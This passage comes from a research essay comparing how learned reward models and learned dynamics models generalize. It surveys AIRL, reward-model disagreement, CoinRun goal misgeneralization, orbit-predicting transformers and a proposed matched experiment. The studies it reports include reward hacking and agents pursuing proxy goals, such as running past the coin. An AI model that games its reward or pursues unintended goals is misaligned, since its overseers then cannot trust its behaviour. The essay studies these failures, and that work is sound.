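Another response is to report a range of predictions. In *Counterfactual Analysis for Structural Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues calculate the highest and lowest outcomes consistent with the observed choices, then examine how mild assumptions narrow the range. This seems the most honest option when a prediction matters and nobody can defend an exact assumption, though a wide range may not be much help to someone deciding on a subsidy.

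### What the firm believes

As in inverse reinforcement learning, the records label every transition but no payoffs, so these studies don't compare rewards and dynamics under equal data. The ambiguity shrinks when economists have data closer to payoff labels, such as the prices of new and scrapped ships. The simulated firm and farmland examples therefore show how much harm ambiguous payoffs can do, but not that payoffs would stay ambiguous if economists could observe them as directly as transitions.

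The economist is also an outsider inferring the firm's aims, whereas an agent that learns from rewards gets feedback on its own actions. An outsider needs to know the transitions that the firm expects, which may differ from those that occur. Economists usually assume that the firm's beliefs are correct. Magnac and Thesmar make this assumption explicitly and call it quite strong. Abbring and colleagues point out that the observed transitions identify people's expectations only because the model assumes that those expectations are rational.

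Manski (2004), in *Measuring Expectations*, argues that without this assumption, researchers can't use people's choices to separate what they believe from what they want. His example is the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money, and both get nothing if the other player refuses. Many proposers offer half, and experimenters have taken this as evidence that people value fairness.

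Suppose a proposer has $12 to split and believes that an offer of *c* dollars, up to $6, has a *c*/(12 − *c*) chance of being accepted. An offer of $4 then succeeds half the time and leaves the proposer $8, for an average of $4. An offer of $6 always succeeds and leaves $6. The proposer's average payoff equals the offer for any offer up to $6, so a completely selfish proposer offers half. A proposer with the same belief who cares equally about both players' payoffs also offers half. Manski combines these two kinds of preference with three kinds of belief, and four of the six combinations lead to an even split. An observer who sees only the $6 offer therefore can't tell whether the proposer is fair or just afraid of a refusal.

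Wrong assumptions about beliefs can also produce wrong conclusions about preferences. Economists who study education often assume that students consider their own ability when they estimate how much a degree would raise their income. Manski shows that if students don't do this, an economist who assumes they do may conclude that students don't care about income. He also doubts that people's expectations are usually correct, because people would have to solve the same inference problems as economists, who still disagree about how much schooling raises earnings.

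This objection weakens the parallel with point 21. The economist knows the market's dynamics, but the firm's own model of them is as hidden as its payoffs. If we can observe only an agent's choices, we can't assume that we know its beliefs and are uncertain only about its goals.

Manski's remedy is to collect a second kind of data by asking people to state their beliefs as probabilities. An experimenter can instead fix the payoffs and infer the beliefs. *Who is More Bayesian* (2025) analyses experiments of this sort, in which people judge which of two cages a sample came from. It notes that if people always choose the cage they think more likely, a range of beliefs fits the choices of someone who reasons perfectly. If their choices are somewhat random, how often they choose each cage shows how confident they are, and enough data identify their beliefs. For the same reason, noisy raters reveal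 how large the differences between returns are.

Economists can sometimes infer both people's beliefs and their payoffs from their choices, without asking them what they believe. *Dynamic decisions under subjective expectations* (An, Hu and Xiao, 2018) considers people who face a final decision date, such as retirement. It assumes that their beliefs about how the world works stay the same as the date approaches, so the changes in their choices over that time help to separate beliefs from preferences. Without a final date, the method needs an extra variable that affects the payoff linearly and whose transitions the economist knows.

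An and colleagues applied their method to American women's decisions about whether to take paid work. They found that low-income households were too optimistic about their income rising. In their simulations, correct beliefs made women with low or middle incomes more likely to work and women with high incomes less likely. These results depend on the assumption that beliefs don't change over time, which rules out learning from experience. If people learn, some of the change in their choices comes from new beliefs, which can bias the method's estimates of their preferences.

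## Experiments on learned rewards that fit the same data

Researchers who simulate robots write the true reward function themselves, so they can check an inferred reward against it, as economists rarely can with the payoffs they infer. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) used simulations to test whether a reward function learned in one environment still works when the dynamics change.

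Their method, AIRL, learns from demonstrations without seeing any rewards. It trains a policy to imitate the demonstrator and, alongside it, a second network that tries to tell the demonstrator's steps from the policy's. The second network's score for each step serves as the policy's reward. Once the imitation is perfect, this score equals the demonstrator's advantage function, which is a shaped reward that depends on the old dynamics. Fu and colleagues therefore split the score into a reward *g* and a potential *h*:

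score = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

After training, the learner discards *h* and keeps *g*. A *g* that depends only on the state can absorb little of the potential. The experiments also included a comparison version in which *g* could depend on the action as well, and that version can absorb the potential.

Fu and colleagues tested state-only and state-action rewards on random worlds with 16 states and four actions, where any action in one particular state earned 1 point and everything else earned nothing. The state-only version recovered the true rewards, while the state-action version learned a shaped advantage function. The researchers then redrew the transition probabilities and computed the best policy for each set of learned rewards. The state-only rewards gave an optimal policy, but the state-action rewards gave one only slightly better than acting at random.

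In a small maze, the agent had to pass a wall on the left during training and on the right during the test. Only the state-only version of AIRL reached the goal consistently. The state-action rewards encouraged the agent to take its old path, which the wall now blocked. A harder test used a simulated four-legged robot, the "ant", that had learned to run forwards. The experimenters shrank and disabled its two front legs, so it needed a new gait. A policy trained on the true reward scored 315.5 on average over five runs, and one trained on AIRL's state-only reward scored 130.3. A reused policy that imitated the original ant scored −58.8, and none of the alternatives moved the ant forwards.

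Performance before the change did not indicate which reward would transfer. On the standard ant task, with 50 demonstrations and no change to the legs, the state-action version scored 1,239, while the state-only version, whose reward did transfer, scored slightly lower at 1,089.

This is true non-identifiability, since more demonstrations by an ant with four good legs would still fit both kinds of reward. AIRL's guarantee gets around this by assuming that the true reward depends only on the state, which was not the case in the A, B, C world. As in the economic studies, the learner had no reward labels, so this was not a comparison on equal data.

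### Reward models that differ only in their seeds

Developers of chatbots usually train a reward model on people's choices between two replies to the same prompt, then use its scores to pick replies or train the chatbot. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) asked how much these scores depend on chance. They pretrained the language model T5 five times at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, which sets the network's starting weights and the sample of text it reads. For each of three tasks, they then trained every copy into a reward model five times, using the same human judgements but different seeds. This gave 25 reward models per size for each task.

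On familiar data the 25 were almost interchangeable. The largest ones, with 3 billion parameters, predicted people's choices between summaries 71.4% of the time, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 points. But when a language model wrote 16 summaries of a text and each reward model picked its favourite, two models with different pretraining seeds chose the same summary only 40% of the time. With 64 summaries, they agreed 26% of the time. Models that shared a pretraining seed agreed more often, in 57% and 43% of cases. (By chance, two models would agree about 6% and 2% of the time.)

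Comparisons of replies, like comparisons of whole episodes, leave a constant undetermined, here one for each prompt. Eisenstein and colleagues fixed it with a small penalty. The constant can't explain why the reward models disagreed, because it never changes which reply to a prompt scores highest. Potentials can't explain it either, because each reply gets a single score. If raters choose as the usual model assumes, unlimited comparisons covering all possible replies would determine every difference between scores for the same prompt. The reward models disagreed because their data were finite and included too few replies like those they later scored. On the chatbot task, they were trained on about 22,000 comparisons.

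The reward models' rankings disagreed more the longer a language model was trained against one of them, especially when the penalty for departing from the original language model was weak.

Reward models could also agree and still be wrong. On the chatbot task, training with three of five reward models made about half the replies lists, although lists made up only about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected replies in the human data. In another task, the labels judged whether a single text was consistent with its source, so the reward had no free constant. All the reward models for that task led to shorter summaries with fewer numbers. Networks with similar inductive biases can learn the same wrong function, so counting disagreements understates how many functions fit the data.

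### More recent disagreements

Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, attached ten scoring layers to one frozen copy of Google's Gemma 2B model and trained them on the same set of about 50,000 comparisons. On standard test questions, the variance of the ten scores for the same reply averaged more than 4. The gap between the preferred and the rejected reply also varied a lot across layers, so their scores differed by more than an added constant.

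The disagreement among the ten layers probably doesn't come from ambiguity, because each layer only takes a weighted sum of 2,048 features, and 50,000 comparisons should be enough to determine those weights almost uniquely. Much of it may instead come from stopping before the layers converged, since Banerjee and colleagues trained them for just half a pass through the data.

A difference in starting point can last longer when the whole base model differs. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, scored every word or word fragment in a model's vocabulary as an answer to questions such as what the greatest thing ever is, in one word. A reward model built on Gemma scored versions of "Love" highest, while one built on Meta's Llama by the same developer, with the same preference data, scored "Freedom" highest. Across ten leading reward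 models, those built on Llama ranked words about individual achievement higher, and those built on Gemma did the same for words about relationships.

Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models from both bases with identical data and settings. The gap narrowed early in training and levelled off about a third of the way through. Larger datasets narrowed it further, and with roughly 100,000 comparisons the difference between Llama and Gemma largely disappeared. This pattern fits limited coverage, since few comparisons directly address whether love is better than freedom, and the base model's tendencies shape the answer until other comparisons bear on the question. But models built on a third base, Qwen, still differed from both after 100,000 comparisons, and it is unclear whether more data would have closed that gap. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found a related pattern in which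 reward models tend to rank text from their own base model higher than other reward models do, whichever preference data they learned from.

Two reward models can rank replies the same way and still produce different language models, so comparing those language models, as researchers often do, can be misleading. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found that equally accurate reward models can lead to different results in training. A reward model could rank every reply correctly and still train a language model slowly because its scores are too close together. In the experiments in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025), the spread of the scores correlated strongly with how much the language model improved, while accuracy alone sometimes did not.

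*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) reports that a reward model's accuracy on the RewardBench 2 test questions correlated negatively with how well it worked for training language models. Accuracy on prompts from the training task was a much better predictor.

### Sixty-nine changes of situation

In *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) trained reward models on one kind of instruction and tested them on another, for 69 pairs. Many of the changes in instruction looked drastic but did little harm to accuracy. A reward model built on LLaMA-30B and trained to judge answers to Python programming problems was right on 84% of questions about US history.

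The models did much worse on tests designed to separate following instructions from behaviour that usually goes with it. After training on ordinary instructions and exam questions, the same base model chose replies that blatantly disobeyed an instruction if the prompt offered $100 for disobeying. Across all 69 tests, it chose correctly 66% of the time on average. Its choices matched those of a much cruder rule 70% of the time. That rule picks the reply to which the original language model assigns a higher probability.

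Clymer and colleagues also compared several ways of training on the same data. On the 15 hardest changes, they measured how much each method improved on the crude rule. They thought the largest possible improvement was 48%.

| Training method | Accuracy without a change of situation | Improvement after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning (LoRA) | 94% | 4% |
| Mass Mean Shift | 86% | 12% |
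| Prompt-tuning | 84% | −1% |

Mass Mean Shift, which judges replies by a direction in the network's internal activity, and prompt-tuning were about equally accurate on data like their training data, but their accuracy differed by 13 points after the data changed. Even Mass Mean Shift did no better or barely better than chance on six of the 15 changes.

Training on no more than 650 examples from the new situation largely removed the problem, bringing the models close to full accuracy on most of the tests. The main cause was therefore that the original training data did not cover that situation well enough, although Clymer and colleagues warn that the extra examples may sometimes have taught new skills or let the models exploit accidental clues.

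Newer reward models still have trouble with unfamiliar preferences. *RMGAP* (2026) pairs four replies in different styles with prompts that each call for one of them, such as a terse legal definition of armed robbery or a chatty explanation for teenagers. Two recent 8-billion-parameter Skywork models averaged 70% and 68%, and an older Skywork model averaged 65%.

### The coin at the end of the level

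Two goals can earn the same rewards throughout training even when every step has an exact reward label. CoinRun is a video game in which the agent starts on the left, dodges obstacles and enemies, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When they then moved the coin to random places, the agents still avoided the obstacles skilfully but usually ran past the coin to the end of the level.

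A reward for touching the coin and a reward for reaching the end wall give the same label on every step of every training level. In the terms of Theorem 3.7, a coin in the middle of a level is an unreachable transition, so its reward can take any value. What the agent pursues then depends on inductive bias, whose effect can differ between parts of the same agent. In this case, the agent's value estimates and its policy learned different wrong goals from the same experience. The value estimates were high beside the end wall, whether or not there was a coin, but when the experimenters let the agent pass through that wall, it kept going right in all 114 cases.

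Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in 2% of training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment with the coin placed anywhere in the last 20% of the level, and the resulting agent handled coins placed anywhere.

Suppose the agent reaches a coin at step 40 and the end wall at step 100. The label at step 40 is 10 if the coin matters and 0 if the wall does, so this single label rules out one of the two reward functions. If the learner saw only the total for each level, more variety wouldn't remove shaping in this way, because every extra state would add its own free potential.

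Some variety in the training data may not be enough for a particular learner to learn the intended reward. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze, then widened the area where the cheese could appear during training. The agent kept using location as a guide until the area was quite large, even though the training data already contradicted that rule. A learner can therefore prefer a simpler reward function that is nearly right, even when the data are enough to identify the correct one.

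*Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) describes networks trained on recordings of an expert to predict the true reward of each step in simple grid worlds and Atari games. Some of the networks learned rules that would fail if the environment changed. The per-step labels removed any ambiguity from reward shaping, but an expert's recordings contain few of the situations that would expose a wrong rule.

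A learned reward can fail to train a new policy even in the same environment. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, found that rewards that had worked for the policy trained alongside them sometimes could not train a new one from scratch. How badly they failed depended partly on which episodes were in the training data. This is plausibly a coverage problem, because a new policy makes mistakes that the first one had stopped making. The corrected rewards in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* did train new policies well in simulations of traffic, glucose control and a pandemic, though the glucose policy got worse with much longer training.

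The 2026 study *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* deliberately created a similar confusion in language models. The training data were all factually correct, but position was a misleading clue. The models' behaviour changed even on kinds of data they had not trained on. Further training without the clue reversed the change, but unevenly.

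### Sorting the failures by cause

Wrong labels can produce the same symptoms without any ambiguity if they convey a clear preference and the model learns it. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) trained reward models on 1,000 pairs of replies, with the harmful reply marked as the better one. The models then also preferred harmful replies when the questions were unrelated and open-ended. Control models trained the same way on a harmless preference showed no such spread.

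The practical difference between the causes is in what would fix them.

| Experiment | Main cause | What would fix it |
|---|---|---|
| Fu and colleagues, moved wall and disabled ant | True non-identifiability | Reward labels on steps, or demonstrations under different dynamics |
| Eisenstein and colleagues, different seeds | Limited coverage and finite data | Comparisons of the replies that the models later judge |
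| Banerjee and colleagues, ten scoring layers | Probably unfinished training | Longer training on the same data |
| Christian and colleagues, different base models | Limited coverage, filled by the base model's habits | More comparisons, at least for Llama and Gemma |
| Clymer and colleagues, 69 changes of situation | Limited coverage | A few hundred examples from the new situation |
| Langosco and colleagues, moved coin | Limited coverage | Levels with the coin elsewhere |
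| *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, reversed labels | Label error | Correct labels |

Only the experiments on AIRL depend on the ambiguity that the proofs describe. Most of the work on language models concerns missing data that someone could in principle collect.

### Would dynamics models disagree less?

The results above could all be correct and still not support point 21. Reward models that fit the same data may disagree in new situations because they model rewards or because they are neural networks. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) points out that medical-imaging models, which are not trained to predict rewards, can also differ substantially out of distribution despite similar validation accuracy, often because of the random seed alone.

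Disagreement between reward models is little evidence of an asymmetry between rewards and dynamics until someone also measures how often dynamics models trained on matched data disagree. Suppose two reward models choose different replies in 60% of hard cases. This would be good evidence of an asymmetry if two dynamics models gave different predictions in only 10% of comparable cases, but no evidence if they also differed in 60%.

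CoinRun supports the sceptic's case particularly well because reaching the coin also ends the level. In the original training levels, the coin and the wall predict the end of the episode equally well. A dynamics model trained on those levels could therefore learn that the wall ends the level, and it would be wrong about the moved coin for the same reason as the reward. The agent still dodged obstacles after the coin was moved, but the obstacles had varied from level to level while the coin's position had not. The training data therefore covered obstacles better than coin positions, so the experiment can't show that goals generalize worse than skills when coverage is equal.

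A fair test would start the reward and dynamics models from the same network and meet all three conditions for equal data. The labels would also need similar amounts of noise, because people's choices between summaries are noisy while many simulators report the next state exactly. The experimenter would check that the two sets of models were equally accurate on familiar data, then apply the same change to both.

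The experimenter would also have to search equally hard for errors in the reward model and the dynamics model. Picking the best of 64 summaries favours any summary that the reward model overrates, so it reveals disagreements that a random sample would miss. A matching test of the dynamics model would have to seek out situations where its errors are unusually large, for example by letting a planner exploit them.

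The sceptic's argument doesn't explain away the failures of shaped rewards in the maze and with the ant, which follow from a proved ambiguity in what can be inferred from demonstrations. It also gives no reason to think that dynamics models would disagree as much as reward models do. Without measurements of both, we can't tell whether there is a large asymmetry between rewards and dynamics or none.

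## Experiments on learned dynamics, alone and beside learned rewards

Dynamics models can also fit their data almost perfectly and still miss the rule that produced it. Planetary orbits are a good test because astronomers could predict them before anyone could explain them. In the early 1600s, Johannes Kepler worked out that each planet follows an ellipse around the sun. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with his law of gravity, in which the force between two bodies is proportional to the product of their masses and falls with the square of their distance. Newton's law also applies to many problems that ellipses don't cover.

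### Accurate orbits without gravity

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a network that predicts orbits learns anything like Newton's law. They simulated 10 million solar systems, each with one sun and up to ten planets, and recorded the positions at intervals of a week or six months. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters, the kind of network behind most language models, to predict the next positions. On solar systems it had never seen, its R² was above 0.9999, meaning it accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the positions. Its squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than if it had repeated the last position.

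Vafa and colleagues then gave the network the new task of predicting the force on each planet. For our solar system, they trained it on 1% of the true forces, and its predictions for the rest were poor. In a larger test with 10,000 simulated systems, they had it predict only the strength of the force. They then used symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, to find the law that its predictions implied. Five samples of simulated galaxies gave five different formulas, all wrong. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), where *m*₁ is one of the two masses, and three of the five did not include the distance.

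The labels were good enough to recover the right law. A much simpler method, with direct access to the masses, positions and velocities, predicted each force from the two most similar training cases. The same search recovered Newton's law from its predictions for all five samples.

A planet's orbit hardly depends on its own mass, because a heavier planet feels a stronger pull but is also harder to move. Its positions therefore reveal its acceleration but not the force on it. Vafa and colleagues reduced this problem by including two labelled observations from every test system, so that only the distance changed between the labelled and unlabelled points. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where both bodies move noticeably and their motion should reveal both masses. The resulting formula was still wrong, making the force fall exponentially with distance and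 leaving out one of the masses.

So the network predicted positions very accurately without learning the true law. For a lone planet, a network that continues ellipses and one that calculates forces predict the same positions, so more orbits of this kind can't show which is right. Their predictions would differ if another star passed close by, but the simulations included no such events and left out the pull between planets. Yudkowsky's point 21 relies on wrong beliefs leading to wrong predictions, which training then corrects. This network made hardly any wrong predictions about positions, so training had almost nothing to correct.

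Vafa and colleagues found a similar result with the board game Othello. They trained five types of network on the move lists of 20 million games, without showing them a board. Each network's top prediction for the next move was legal more than 99% of the time. The researchers then trained networks to reconstruct the board from the moves. Many reconstructed boards were wrong, but a wrong board often allowed exactly the same next moves as the true one.

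Vafa and colleagues tested how the networks grouped positions by attaching arbitrary yes-or-no labels to boards, training each network on 100 examples and checking whether it treated different boards differently. On a scale from 0 (uninformative) to 1 (perfect), the transformer scored 0.63 for boards with different legal moves, but only 0.46 for different boards with the same legal moves. It had partly merged boards that were equivalent for predicting the next move, much as a value-equivalent model merges outcomes that a planner values equally. It had still learned a good deal about the board. When later trained to tell which colour had more pieces, it reached 96% accuracy, compared with 75% for the same network without the training on games.

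### Networks that do learn the law

Networks can recover Newton's law of gravitation if their design rules out enough alternatives. As Vafa and colleagues point out, Lemos and colleagues did this in 2023 with orbital data and a network that had Newton's laws of motion built in.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, showed that much weaker assumptions can be enough. They traced part of the failure to how the transformer received positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, and the network started with no information about which bins were adjacent. Even after training, its internal map of space was so distorted that a circular orbit appeared as four blurry clouds. A network that can't represent distances accurately is unlikely to learn a law that depends on the square of the distance.

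Liu and colleagues replaced the bins with ordinary coordinates. They also added noise to the past positions during training, so the network learned to recover from small errors that would otherwise build up and send the planet into the sun. The network then predicted orbits well, but what it calculated internally depended on how many past positions it was given. With 100 positions, the researchers could read the shape of the ellipse from its internal activity almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). With only two, they could read the force almost perfectly (0.999) and the ellipse less well (about 0.9).

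A general-purpose network can therefore learn something close to Newton's law, but networks that saw more past positions predicted the orbits more accurately, so anyone choosing a network by its predictions would have chosen one that had learned Kepler's ellipses. Two positions were enough only because the sun had the same mass in every simulation. If its mass varies, as it did in Vafa and colleagues' simulations, two positions show how fast a planet is moving but not how strongly the sun pulls on it. Liu and colleagues expect the force-based network to do better in very unfamiliar situations, but they call this speculation and did not test it.

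Results from video models are more encouraging for learned dynamics. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?*, trained six image-to-video models on 5,206 simulated videos of a lamp hanging from a ceiling during an earthquake. The training penalized errors in the video and included no physical law. Before this training, none of the six could produce a normal swing. Afterwards, the best model, Wan, placed the lamp on average within 19 millimetres, or less than one pixel, of its true horizontal position. When the researchers halved, switched or stopped the shaking halfway through, Wan's lamp followed the change accurately in 60 of 63 cases.

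A harder test concerned how long each swing takes. A pendulum's true period is 7.1% longer at 60 degrees than at 10, although the standard formula for small swings gives the same period however far it swings. Five of the six models reproduced this lengthening after seeing two seconds of a true swing, even though the effects behind it made up only 0.74% of the squared displacement in the training videos.

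Given only a single frame, only Wan reproduced the effect, in three of four runs. Hunyuan left the lamp frozen at 60 degrees. When Hunyuan was given two seconds of motion, its lamp swung correctly, so the model had learned the law but could not infer the lamp's state from one frame. Li and colleagues also tested a double pendulum and a rocking block, and found that the models learned sustained motion better than brief impacts. Dreamer's reward models had similar trouble with rewards confined to a single step, so part of that trouble may come from short events in general rather than from rewards.

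Wider tests show that physically wrong videos can still look convincing. *Principia* (2026) covers eight phenomena in about 500 scenes. It checks the relation between two moving objects, because each motion can seem plausible by itself while the pair breaks a physical law. *World Models' Last Exam in Physics* (2026) measures quantities in generated videos, such as whether the distance an object falls grows with the square of the time. Across 40 tasks, the eight models tested were better at keeping a video coherent from one frame to the next than at passing the physical tests.

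### Rewards and dynamics from the same experience

These experiments involved no reward models, so they can't show whether dynamics models or reward models generalize further. A few studies train both, or something close to both, on the same experience.

MuZero learns rewards and dynamics together, but its internal state does not have to represent the environment, as long as it helps to predict rewards, values and the policy (*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, 2019). In *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023), He, Moerland and colleagues trained 80 MuZero agents on three games. From a sample of states, they compared the predicted and true rewards for every possible sequence of four or eight actions. The errors were larger for sequences the agent was less likely to choose. Without guidance from the agents' learned policies, the search for good actions failed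 completely in two of the games.

MuZero's dynamics and reward parts learn from the same steps, and each step has a label for the reward but none for the next state. He and colleagues also measured only the predicted rewards, which come out wrong if either part is wrong. The cause is fairly clear in Cart Pole, one of their games. The usual version gives one point for every step until a balanced pole falls, so an error in the total is almost certainly an error about when the pole falls. In the other games, either part could be responsible.

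*Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (2026) divides the error in a predicted reward into the part caused by a wrong predicted state and the part the reward model would add even in the right state. In the worst case, doubling the number of steps an agent plans ahead quadruples the effect of errors in the dynamics but only doubles the effect of the reward model's own errors. Someone who tests both models by letting them run freely could therefore mistake errors in the dynamics for errors in the reward model.

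The result that looks most favourable to point 21 comes from a robot arm. Tang, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *RoboScape-R*, collected more than 300,000 simulated attempts at tasks such as picking up a vegetable and placing it on a plate, and trained world models on the attempts from 80% of the scenes. They compared four sources of reward:

- a hand-written rule that reads the simulator's true state
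- a small network that scores camera images
- a reward output attached to the world model's internal state
- a picture of the finished task, generated by a world model, which the system compares with the current view

In a new scene, the hand-written rule and the generated picture gave sensible rewards for a successful attempt. The output attached to the world model did worse, and the separate network did worst.

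Unequal training coverage could explain this result, so it may not show that knowledge of the dynamics carried over to the new scene while learned rewards did not. Tang and colleagues say that the separate network had not trained on the new scene, whereas the world model had learned from a huge range of scenes. The comparison also shows the rewards for only one attempt, and the world model had learned from labels marking when each task was finished, which are themselves a kind of reward label. Robots trained inside the world model succeeded more often in new scenes than those trained in the ordinary simulator (84% against 55% for one robot policy on the pick-and-place task), but they had also practised in more scenes.

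Some engineers already build systems on the assumption that dynamics generalize further. *Beyond Penalization* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for learning from a fixed log. When the agent considers an action unusual for the log, a learned dynamics model predicts where it leads. The method encourages the action if the predicted state has a high value and is familiar, since value estimates for unfamiliar states are unreliable. Otherwise it discourages the action. The dynamics model and the value estimates are learned from the same steps, and the method did well on standard benchmarks. But Wang and colleagues did not measure whether the dynamics predictions were more reliable than the values. The method also learns no reward function, and a value can be wrong even if every reward is known exactly, because it is a forecast of many future rewards.

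The artificial control task of Timor and colleagues comes closest to a fair comparison, because every example had an exact label, but it included no unfamiliar situations. The errors are also hard to compare directly, because one is squared error in a reward and the other is squared error across a whole state. The point where the fitted curves cross therefore has no particular meaning. It falls at about 700 examples, with larger errors for rewards before it and for dynamics after it.

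| Study | Same states covered | Label on every step | Separate scores for rewards and dynamics | Test on unfamiliar situations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | Yes | Rewards only | No | Yes |
| Tang and colleagues | No | Differs between methods | No | Yes |
| Wang and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No | Only through the agent's performance |
| Timor and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

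In *RENEW* (2026), Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy trained dynamics models on the kind of label that people normally use for rewards. A program compared pairs of imagined runs and picked the one closer to the true dynamics. In several small games, a network needed around a million of these choices to do about as well as one trained on 1,000 observed transitions. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, the average errors were 0.018 and 0.020. In a sliding-tile puzzle, however, a million choices gave a much smaller error than 1,000 transitions did.

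So dynamics also become harder to learn when the labels are comparisons. This supports the view that much of the usual difference between rewards and dynamics comes from how people label them. But Bhamidipaty and colleagues did not train a reward model on the same number of comparisons, so their result can't show how much of the difference labeling explains.

### The missing experiment

None of these studies matches rewards and dynamics fully and then tests both in unfamiliar situations. A simulated robot vacuum cleaner would be enough to do this. The robot would already know how it moves around the flat, and would have to learn only how much charge each step uses, which is part of the dynamics, and how many points each step earns, which is the reward. Both are single numbers, and the log would record them for every step with the same amount of noise relative to how much they vary. Coverage,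 label count and information per label would then be as equal as an experimenter can make them.

The two rules must also be equally complex. One option is to generate random rules and use each one for charge in half the simulations and for points in the other half. But the two learning problems would then differ only in name, so their average errors would have to be equal. This version is still worth running as a check, because any gap would reveal a mistake in the set-up.

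To learn something about point 21, the experimenter would need real rules, such as charge readings from a real robot and an owner's ratings of its steps. The networks should also start with general training on other data, because Yudkowsky and Soares are making a claim about capable learners. The experimenter could match the rules' difficulty by choosing ones that an untrained network learns from the same number of examples on familiar floors.

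The robot would then face two changes. In one, it meets carpet for the first time, so neither rule has any data on it. In the other, someone moves a door, so the robot takes familiar steps in a new order. The experimenter would tell the robot the door's new position so that mistakes about movement don't affect the results.

The dynamics test should include only cases that a learner could reasonably get right. In *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (2026), a model of text-based games predicted 99.7% of new observations exactly when they followed from what the agent had already seen, but only 26% when they revealed an object the agent had not seen. A model cannot deduce what is in a closed cupboard, so a dynamics test with many such cases would unfairly favor the reward model in the comparison.

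The experimenter should measure errors by how much they worsen the robot's decisions. *Dual-Frontier* (2026) proves that a tiny error in the dynamics can reverse the ranking of two actions, while a very large one can make no difference. Suppose one route to the dock works 50% of the time and another works 49% of the time. If the robot's model puts the second route at 51%, the robot will choose the wrong one. Another model might be completely wrong about where the robot's last move leads, but this doesn't matter if no reward depends on it. Counting reversed rankings would also be misleading, because choosing the 49% route lowers the chance of reaching the dock by only one percentage point.

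A better measure is how many points the robot loses. The robot would plan once with the learned rule for points and the true rule for charge, and once the other way round. Mistakes about charge also lose points, because a robot with a flat battery stops earning them. To put both losses on the same scale, the experimenter could divide each by the points the robot loses when that rule is replaced with a constant average. Mathematical bounds are too loose to replace this measurement. Timor and colleagues proved a limit on how much errors in rewards and dynamics can change a policy's predicted return, but the typical change in their tests was about 29 times smaller than the limit in one set of problems and 286 times smaller in another. *AnyGoal* similarly reports planning success alongside prediction error, because a model with a low average error can still miss a small change that matters for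 the task.

### What each explanation predicts

A second arm of the experiment would replace the step-by-step labels for points with one total per run, and keep the labels for charge on every step. Each run would start and end at the dock with an empty bin, so the totals would not constrain the potentials. A third arm would use totals for charge and step-by-step labels for points. If each run has 100 steps, the experimenter could collect 100 times as many runs to get as many totals as there were step labels originally.

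| Explanation | Step labels for both | Totals for points | Totals for charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels are too sparse | No gap | Points worse, but extra runs close the gap | Charge worse, but extra runs close the gap |
| Totals are ambiguous | No gap | Points can stay worse after the door moves, however many runs there are | Charge can stay worse after the door moves, however many runs there are |
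| Learners extend physics better than wishes | Points worse on carpet | Wider gap on carpet | Narrower gap on carpet |

These explanations could all be partly right. Even if the totals fit more than one rule, training can still happen to produce a good one, as it did with the penalty on large values in the A, B, C world. The experimenter would need to train many networks from different starting points. Across enough runs, the networks should all give the same totals but could still differ on individual steps.

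The column with step labels for both matters most for point 21. If the reward model did worse there on carpet, neither sparse labels nor ambiguous totals could be the reason. If the two models did equally well, Yudkowsky could object that matching the difficulty had removed the difference he was talking about, since the laws of physics may be simpler than what people want. The experimenter could then repeat the test with rules of unequal difficulty. A gap that appeared only in that version would support Yudkowsky's conclusion that knowledge of the world generalizes further, but the reason would be that people's wishes are complicated, not that the labels leave them ambiguous.

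## Large language models: do values generalize less far than knowledge?

No one has yet run the matched experiment on a robot, but developers run a rough version of it with every new language model. They teach the model facts, skills and ways of behaving, then see which of these carry over to situations not covered in training. Language models are much closer than a vacuum cleaner to the systems Yudkowsky had in mind in point 21. But the results are hard to interpret, because values could carry over badly for several reasons unrelated to ambiguous rewards.

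### Arguments that do not need ambiguity

In 2022 the AI safety researcher Ramana Kumar collected nine arguments that capabilities generalize further than alignment, and seven against that claim. He thought neither Yudkowsky nor Soares had defended it in much detail. His list includes arguments from Soares's free parameter, human evolution and experiments like CoinRun, but also some that would hold even if only one reward function fitted the data.

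One argument is that competence has a shorter description than alignment. A few principles of good reasoning may cover a huge range of tasks, but there may be no short rule for doing what one's owner means. A learner that prefers simple functions would then pick up competence sooner and extend it more accurately. Kumar lists a related argument about knowledge, that the world obeys simpler laws than human values do. Equal data would not remove either advantage, because both depend on inductive bias.

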